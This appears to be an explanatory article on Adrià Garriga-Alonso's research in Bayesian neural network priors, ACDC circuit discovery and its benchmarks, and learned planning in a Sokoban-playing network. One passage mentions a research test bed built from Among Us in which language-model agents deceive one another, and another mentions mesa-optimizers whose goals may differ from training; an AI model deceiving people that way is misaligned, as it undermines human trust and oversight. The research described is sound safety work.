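# Adrià Garriga-Alonso's work on circuit discovery and learned planning, and his views on AI alignment

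## Who is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and what did he work on before interpretability?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety and on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. He is known mainly for two joint projects, ACDC, a method that automates the search for the part of a network behind a given behaviour, and a series of papers on a small network that learned to plan in the puzzle game Sokoban. In the computer science bibliography dblp, Arthur Conmy is listed first on the ACDC paper and Thomas Bush on the best-known paper about planning in Sokoban. Since late 2025, Garriga-Alonso has also argued that current methods will probably be enough to align AI, meaning to make it act on the values its developers intend.

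Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied computer science at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and at Oxford, then took a doctorate at Cambridge under Carl Rasmussen. On his Cambridge page, he gave his subject as reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes and listed the value alignment problem among his other interests. The university's calendar, talks.cam, lists talks by him on "Embedded Agency" and on ways to keep AI systems from causing side effects, so his interest in safety predates his interpretability work. After his doctorate he joined Redwood Research, where he worked on causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a neural network. He later moved to FAR.AI, which now describes him in the past tense. He has worked independently since about December 2025, and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, lists him as independent.

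Describing his later work requires a few terms. An activation is a number that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations can correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so researchers also use interventions, in which they change some activations and observe how the output changes. When the output is a probability distribution, they often measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows large when q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under p.

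Model-free reinforcement learning trains a network by reward alone, with no planning procedure or model of the environment built in. The network might still learn to pursue a goal by internal reasoning, which would make it a mesa-optimizer, and that goal might differ from the training objective. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Garriga-Alonso said his main goal was to find out whether and how networks acquire goals and agency. He wrote that "we're probably in a safer world" if they turn out not to plan.

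At MATS, Garriga-Alonso takes two scholars, meets them weekly and wants them to settle on a shared project by the middle of the second week. He looks for people who iterate quickly on experiments and discourages those who want to do lots of theory. His proposed projects range from trial runs of future training methods to software that makes a model's outputs exactly reproducible. In spring 2025 he also co-wrote several posts on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One post covers how correlated features break these tools, and another covers how sparsity itself causes problems. With lead author Satvik Golechha, he built a test bed from the social deception game Among Us, in which language-model agents deceive one another because the game rewards it.

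### Convolutional networks with infinitely many filters

His doctoral work was about uncertainty. Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a prior, p(w), which expresses beliefs about the weights before any data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels given the weights, and rescaling gives the posterior. Predictions are averaged over the posterior, so they are less certain when plausible networks disagree.

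Hardly anyone has beliefs about a neural network's individual weights, so most practitioners default to the isotropic Gaussian prior, which draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero. In his thesis, *Priors in finite and infinite Bayesian convolutional neural networks* (2021), Garriga Alonso set out to examine this default and find a better prior.

One way to judge a prior over weights is by the distribution over functions it implies. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and random, independent weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and kernel determine it completely, and the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs. Gaussian processes are attractive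 because exact Bayesian regression with them takes only linear algebra.

Other researchers had extended Neal's result to deep networks, but only fully connected ones, which ignore the layout of an image. *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison, 2018) extended it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel.

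The proof works through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, every activation is a sum of pixel values multiplied by Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian, and different channels are independent because they have separate weights. An activation in the second layer is a sum of independent and identically distributed contributions from the first layer's channels, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as the number of channels grows. The second layer's channels are uncorrelated because the weights are independent with mean zero, and since the channels are also jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The same argument therefore applies to each later layer, up to the output. This version of the proof takes the number of channels to infinity in one layer after another. An appendix covers the harder case where all the layers grow together.

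The kernel follows the same route. Let β² be the variance of the biases (constants added at each layer), ω² the scale of the weight variance, and C the number of channels in the input image. For two images X and X′, the covariance of the first-layer activations at position μ is

K¹(μ) = β² + (ω²/C) · Σ X(i, ν) · X′(i, ν),

where the sum runs over the image's channels i and the pixels ν in the patch that the filter covers at μ. For each later layer,

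Kˡ⁺¹(μ) = β² + ω² · Σ Vˡ(ν),

where V is the expected product of the two images' activations at ν after the network's nonlinear function. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, V has a closed form that needs only the two variances and the covariance at that position.

Computing the kernel for a pair of images takes surprisingly little work, about as much as running the network once with one filter per layer. Only the covariances at matching positions matter in each layer, even though a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, which ought to make every position covary with every other. The cross terms vanish because the output layer has a single position and the weights within a filter are independent.

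On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the kernel of a 32-layer residual network (one with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers) misclassified 0.84% of the test images. Earlier Gaussian processes without a trained network inside them had error rates between 1.17% and 1.34%, while an ordinary trained residual network had an error rate of 0.41%. Garriga-Alonso and his co-authors also drew 10,000 random networks of finite size and found that their outputs matched the theory well at around 100 channels, which is within the range used in practice.

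In the thesis, he took the result as a sign that a convolutional network's architecture contributes more than people had thought, and its learned features less. But MNIST is an easy test, and the trained network's lead is not small. The infinite limit also loses the spatial correlations that are the main reason for using convolutions. In *Correlated weights in infinite limits of deep convolutional neural networks* (2021), Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk traced this loss to the prior's assumption that weights are independent, not to the infinite limit. The spatial correlations survive if neighbouring weights in a filter are correlated.

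### Samplers that can never pass their own check

Finite networks have no such formula, so researchers sample weights from the posterior instead. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual gold standard, treats the weights as the position θ of a particle with momentum m, moving over a landscape whose low points are probable settings. A computer must simulate this motion in steps of size h, which introduces error.

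The Metropolis–Hastings correction removes the error by rejecting some of the moves. It accepts a move with probability equal to the following ratio, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one:

[target(new) / target(old)] × [g(new → old) / g(old → new)]

Here g is the probability density with which the sampler makes a given move, with momentum reversed for the reverse move. Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021) proved in *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* that this ratio is always zero for several popular samplers, including stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

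These samplers first compute a new momentum m′ from the old momentum m, the gradient and fresh random noise. They then use m′ to update the position, so with unit mass and step size h, θ′ = θ + h·m′. A return trip starts from θ′ with momentum −m′ and must arrive at θ with momentum −m, so θ = θ′ − h·m. Both equations hold only if m = m′, which has probability zero because the noise is continuous. The return trip is therefore impossible, so the ratio is zero and the correction rejects every move, however small the step.

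The samples still have some value, because smaller steps bring the simulation closer to the true motion. But researchers can no longer correct the remaining error or monitor it through the acceptance rate.

Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin fixed this by reviving gradient-guided Monte Carlo, a scheme Alan Horowitz published in 1991. Each step partly refreshes the momentum with noise, applies half of the gradient update, moves the position, applies the other half using the gradient at the new position, and partly refreshes the momentum again. Because noise is added both before and after the move, the sampler can reverse the move, so the acceptance probability is positive.

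Computing the exact acceptance ratio requires the whole dataset, but stochastic gradients are meant to use only a small batch at a time. Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin built on a scheme that delays this computation. A sampler might make ten passes through the data with stochastic gradients, then use one more pass to compute a single acceptance probability. In their test on an image-classification network, however, the acceptance probability came close to one only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, far below normal practice, so exact sampling was possible but slow.

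### What trained weights suggest about priors

Better sampling mattered because something seemed wrong with Bayesian neural networks. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way by stochastic gradient descent. Predictions improved when they replaced the posterior with a "cold" one,

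p(w | D)^(1/T) ∝ [p(D | w) · p(w)]^(1/T),

where D is the data and the temperature T is below one. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior; lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks. The improvement is the cold posterior effect. It is awkward for Bayesians, because T = 1 should be best if the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampling works. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior.

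*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober et al., 2021), on which Garriga-Alonso shared first authorship, tested that suspicion. He and his colleagues trained ordinary networks with no prior and examined the weights. In a fully connected network, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more very large values and more values near zero. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. These results suggested heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, they suggested a Gaussian prior in which the covariance between two weights decays with their distance inside the filter.

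They then sampled from the posterior under each prior, using the gradient-guided scheme.

| Network | Prior suggested by trained weights | Predictive performance | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Heavy-tailed | Better in nearly all cases | Gone, or even reversed |
| Small convolutional | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly better | Largely unchanged |
| Residual (CIFAR-10 photographs) | Correlated Gaussian | Better, mostly at low temperatures | Somewhat larger |

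So a poor prior can explain the effect in fully connected networks. In the residual network, which is closer to what people use for images, a better prior helped mostly at low temperatures, which made the effect larger. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in convolutional networks but also made predictions worse. Even in fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors helped little or not at all on a set of small regression problems.

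Fortuin and colleagues also noticed that the effect nearly disappeared in the residual network when they stopped adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation.

### What causes the cold posterior effect?

Much of the later argument was about data augmentation. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues concluded in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) that the effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". One proposed reason was that randomly altered copies of an image do not give a valid likelihood.

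Nabarro, Garriga-Alonso, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation directly in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. They averaged the network's output over all the altered copies of an image before comparing it with the label, which gives a valid likelihood. They could compute this likelihood exactly when the set of alterations was small and fixed. The cold posterior effect persisted, so an invalid likelihood cannot fully explain it.

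In practice, augmentation was still the main trigger. Kapoor and colleagues reported in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) that the effect nearly disappears without augmentation, including in all of Wenzel's examples. Bachmann and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). They modelled the correlation between copies of the same image and proved that, under that model, changing the temperature approximates the correct posterior.

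Noci and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), showed that augmentation, the prior and data curation can each produce the effect on their own. Curation can do so because dataset makers often keep only images whose labels several people agree on, so each label carries more evidence than the likelihood accounts for. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that errors in the prior or likelihood produce the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits the data. Zhang also showed that a cold posterior is itself an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, which makes tuning the temperature look less like a break with Bayesian principles. In *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors also did better outside image classification, in reinforcement learning on a set of small video games.

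The most recent addition applies even when the model is correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied linear regression with the correct prior, the correct likelihood and no augmentation. They replaced the exact posterior with a common approximation, the closest distribution by KL divergence that treats all weights as independent. They proved that, on average over inputs like the training data, this approximation is at least as uncertain as the exact posterior, although researchers usually regard it as overconfident. Lowering the temperature corrects the excess uncertainty. For inputs unlike the training data, a temperature above one can work better.

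## How can the part of a network behind a behaviour be found and checked?

A computational graph represents a network as a diagram of its calculations. Each node is an operation, and an edge from u to v means that v uses u's output as an input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, running from input to output, that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. Each component therefore has an edge to every later one. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads and about 32,000 edges.

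To test a circuit, researchers remove the edges outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. The node at the end of a removed edge still needs an input, so they usually substitute the activation the network computes on a different text. Substituting zeros is simpler, but it can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

### Causal scrubbing

By 2022, researchers had published explanations of several behaviours, but few had worked on how to measure whether such an explanation was right. That December, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a general test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* series describes the test's central idea, which is that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations one can swap without changing the behaviour.

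Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a network works by randomly swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. For example, suppose a network checks whether parentheses balance, and a researcher thinks that one of its heads matters only because it detects whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. The head's activation on one sequence should then be interchangeable with its activation on any other sequence that starts the same way. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis should be interchangeable with those from any input. The usual score is 100% if the scrubbed network does as well as the original and 0% if it does no better than a random baseline.

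Redwood Research used the method to refine an explanation of induction in a small language model. Induction means completing a repeated pattern. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model predicts "ley".

A known weakness of the method is that it can require a lot of computation. When a node feeds several later nodes, a detailed hypothesis may require a different substitute along each path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of successive branching points. Ten such points with two branches each make 1,024 paths, and each path needs part of a run of the network. The method also needs a person to supply the hypothesis.

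### How ACDC finds a circuit

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) generates hypotheses by itself. It considers only very simple ones, in which each edge either matters or does not, so each is quick to test. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, with Garriga-Alonso as last author, designed it to copy what researchers had been doing by hand (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023).

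A researcher first chooses a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and nearly always picks a later year. The researcher also prepares a corrupted version of each sentence whose starting year ends in 01, so that almost any completion gives a later year. Finally, the researcher chooses the level of detail, for example whole attention heads or individual neurons.

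The search starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, ACDC takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the activation on that edge with the one from the corrupted sentence. If G is the full model, H the current subgraph and H′ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

KL(G ‖ H′) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise it restores the edge.

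Suppose three heads, A, B and C, feed the output and τ is 0.10. The subgraph starts identical to the model, so the KL divergence between their outputs starts at zero.

| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Delete |
| B → output | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.45 | Keep |
| C → output | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Delete |

Only B's edge remains. The final divergence of 0.13 is above the threshold because τ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total. In a larger network, ACDC would then test the edges into B. If A and C feed nothing else, the edges into them no longer affect the output, so ACDC would delete those too.

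### How well does it work?

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. This run's metric, unlike the one above, was the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones.

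Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted. Subnetwork Probing (SP) trains a mask over the network's components, with a penalty for keeping too many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to rank components by importance and keeps the top ones. They measured how well each method, over a range of thresholds, separated the edges in the hand-found circuit from the rest. The score is an area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Besides Greater-Than, the tasks were indirect object identification (IOI) and docstrings. In IOI, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave some milk to" with the name of the other person, "John". In the docstring task, the model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

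| Task | Metric | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task-specific | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task-specific | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC did best on all three tasks when it used KL divergence, but only on docstrings when it used the metrics that earlier researchers had chosen for each task. With the earlier metric for Greater-Than, it scored below chance on that task, even though the 68-edge circuit came from a run with the same metric. A good result at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of how well ACDC works in general. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, partly because searching for the best task score can produce a circuit that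 does the task better than the full model.

The threshold also determines which components a run finds. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It missed the "negative" heads, which push the model away from the right answer. A run with τ = 0.00398 found negative heads, but it kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

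The order in which ACDC tests components matters when two of them can do the same job. If either of two heads is enough to produce the output, deleting one changes nothing, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network and found that the order of testing heads also affected ACDC's results on induction.

The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges in a more detailed graph sometimes took several hours, even though GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards.

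### Which methods have overtaken it?

Attribution patching reduces the cost by estimating the effect of every edge at once. For a component with activation a on the original input and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of the swap on a metric m is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

The gradients come from a single backward pass through the network, so the number of runs no longer depends on the number of edges. Conmy helped develop the version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP). Its estimates are crude, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they explain only about 27% of the variation in the true effects on the docstring task. EAP still recovers known circuits better than ACDC because it mainly needs to rank the edges correctly. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the original and corrupted inputs, which helps when the gradient at the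 original input is near zero.

Edge pruning trains a mask over all the edges together. In GPT-2 it finds circuits that match the model's behaviour as well as those from ACDC or EAP, with less than half as many edges. Researchers have also applied it to a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times larger than the models usually studied with automated methods.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark to compare such methods on four language models. One of its scores starts from the faithfulness of a circuit C,

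f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component replaced, and m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the corrupted input. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the model. The score averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so zero is best. EAP-IG did best on average.

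The comparison includes exact edge patching, a method closely related to ACDC, but not ACDC itself. Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect by actually swapping the edge. It is too slow for the larger models, and it was not always more accurate. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.02, about the same as EAP-IG's 0.03. It did much worse than EAP-IG in Qwen-2.5, which has about four times as many parameters, scoring 0.49 against 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had given it fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. It also tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing several edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

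Progress since then has come partly from combining methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported on a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This second approach matched the best earlier methods on most tasks but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 (0.45 against 0.09).

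*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method that takes interactions between components into account. Across twelve pairs of model and task, its circuits scored a total of 9.1 out of a possible 12 for closeness to the model, while those of a rival method, MAttr, scored 1.0. MAttr did better on a measure that rewards circuits for outperforming the model. *MechRL* (2026) aims to reduce the work of starting from scratch for each behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges, and the agent then finds circuits for behaviours that were not in its training.

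ACDC still occasionally outperforms newer methods. The method in *IBCircuit* (2026) beat ACDC on IOI but did worse at recovering the hand-found Greater-Than circuit. That is weak evidence for either method, because nobody knows whether the hand-found circuit is right.

### Networks with a known circuit

One way to test a method for finding circuits is to build networks whose circuits are known in advance. An existing tool, Tracr, compiles short programs into transformers, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network. Garriga-Alonso proposed training more realistic networks with known circuits, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues did so with him through MATS in *InterpBench* (2024).

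They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had developed. The trainer assigns each step of a program to a component of a transformer and takes two inputs, a base and a source. The program and the transformer both run on the base input, except that one step and its assigned component take the values they would have on the source input. Training rewards the transformer for matching the program's output.

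This leaves a gap because the trainer never intervenes on the unassigned components. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component computes exactly that, while two unassigned components add x and subtract x. Their contributions cancel, so the network passes every check. But if the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping only the activation of the component that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8. Strict interchange intervention training also swaps the activations of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, components outside the circuit often affected the output after ordinary training but hardly did after strict training.

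InterpBench contains 86 such transformers, of which 85 implement small programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. On the 16 main models, ACDC was significantly better than SP (p ≈ 0.0004), although it had been hard to tell which was better on circuits found by hand. ACDC also beat plain EAP, which may have done worse because the gradients in these networks are unusually small. ACDC and the newer EAP-IG did not differ significantly in accuracy, so EAP-IG's advantage in this test was its speed.

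These networks are very small, and each does only one task, while a language model does many. The circuits may also not be perfectly clean, because some components outside them affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them. The benchmark is most useful as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to work on large ones. Others have extended it beyond finding circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do.

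### Do published circuits pass formal tests?

For circuits in ordinary models there is no answer key, but one can still test the properties that a true circuit should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, with Garriga-Alonso among the co-authors, defined three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
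- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence means that information about the task survives outside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every edge matters. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing each original edge with the effect of removing an added one, which should be useless.

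Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. The two compiled by Tracr passed all three tests, as they should. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, the only two from GPT-2 Small, failed all three. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a violation, and they did not measure how often the tests miss a violation.

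Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit is sufficient if it matches the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were sufficient even when compared with random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit is partially necessary if, at least 90% of the time, removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed this second test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

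The published circuits are far from arbitrary, but imprecise. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. The Greater-Than result makes ACDC's 68 edges look better, since many of the edges ACDC left out may never have belonged in the circuit.

### Worst cases

These scores are all averages or counts over many inputs, so they can hide rare but severe failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. For each of three tasks, they combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs for all million pairs.

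They also worked out how many samples such a search needs. To bound the p-th percentile of the divergence, they use a slightly higher percentile of the sample, p + ε. With n independent samples, this is a true upper bound with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nε²). An exact binomial calculation gives a much stronger guarantee, showing that 1,049 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence when ε is half a percentage point.

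Their main test could pair any corrupted input with any ordinary one, so the place and the object in an IOI sentence might change along with the names. These conditions are harsher than those under which researchers had found the circuits. A second test kept the original pairing, in which only the relevant details change.

| Circuit | Mean KL, original pairing | Worst KL, original pairing | Mean KL, any pairing | Worst KL, any pairing |
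|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The IOI and docstring circuits failed badly on some ordinary inputs, even with the original pairing. In one example, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and the text stops just before naming the person to whom Jacob gives a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the worst sentence was about a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, which led the circuit to predict "file", a variable name from the wrong function.

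Even in its ten worst cases under the harsher test, the Greater-Than circuit gave the same top answer as the full model. It failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, but the results are compatible. In Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, the circuit puts 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full model. A small but consistent shortfall like this is enough to fail the equivalence test, although the circuit still gives the right answer.

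## How does a network that was never taught to plan make plans in Sokoban?

Garriga-Alonso's other main project studies a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The network's behaviour unfolds over dozens of steps, whereas choosing a year to complete a sentence takes a single prediction. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For example, a box pushed into a corner can never leave it, so the player can no longer win if that corner is not a target. A box that reaches a target too early can also block the only route for the others.

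In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. Each level has four boxes on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge. The network gains reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and loses a little reward with every step.

Their most reliable design was the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer combines the small filters of a convolutional network with a memory that lasts from one move to the next. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. The version Garriga-Alonso and his colleagues later trained has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small.

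The DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Guez and colleagues then gave it up to ten thinking steps, in which it received the opening position again and its moves had no effect. These steps added computation but no new information. They raised the DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time. But a network could pass all three tests using many learned rules of thumb, so the next step was to examine its internal computations.

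### Having a plan and searching for one

Garriga-Alonso was last author of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model can predict those actions from its activations, and if editing the activations changes the actions accordingly. The stronger claim is that a network searches, meaning that it generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. For example, a driver can follow a memorised route, which is a plan, without comparing it with other routes first.

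*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which Garriga-Alonso co-authored, uses a definition closer to the second claim. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on a DRC. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. Similar probes given the board instead of the activations did much worse.

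Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate during thinking steps. Several routes seemed to grow at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, which resembled a classical method called bidirectional search. That comparison came from looking at examples.

To test whether the plan causes the behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in 200 they were for pushing a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

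| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These levels are deliberately easy, and both routes work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on levels that an earlier DRC had failed to solve. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and their agent probe scored 72.3%. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real moves that the probe finds. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

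They then changed the planned direction on a single square. For activations h and a probe direction p, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score, p·h, to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) · p/‖p‖²

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. On average, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in 49.3% of cases for box directions and 7.1% for agent directions. Many of the box interventions failed because the new push would have trapped the box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also reported a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. By this measure, the success rate was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

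The low agent figures are compatible with Bush's success rates above 90%, because Bush and colleagues blocked an entire route at every step, while a single-square edit leaves the rest of the old plan in place. The agent's path also depends largely on where the boxes have to go, so the box directions contain most of the plan.

In October 2026, Du and Chung reported a replication by AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of agents Bush's research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the original study's 11 main findings. They did better with probes than with interventions, and they missed the bidirectional planning. Chung co-authored the original study, and it may have been in the models' training data. But other agent systems built on the same models recovered at most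 19.2% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

### Pacing

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, so training should discourage this. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues compared the behavior to people pacing while they think. They hypothesized that the cycles serve the same purpose as thinking steps.

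Extra thinking time helps the DRC mainly by preventing greedy mistakes. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra steps. If cycles also give the network time to think, they should occur when its plan is poor, and the plan should improve during them.

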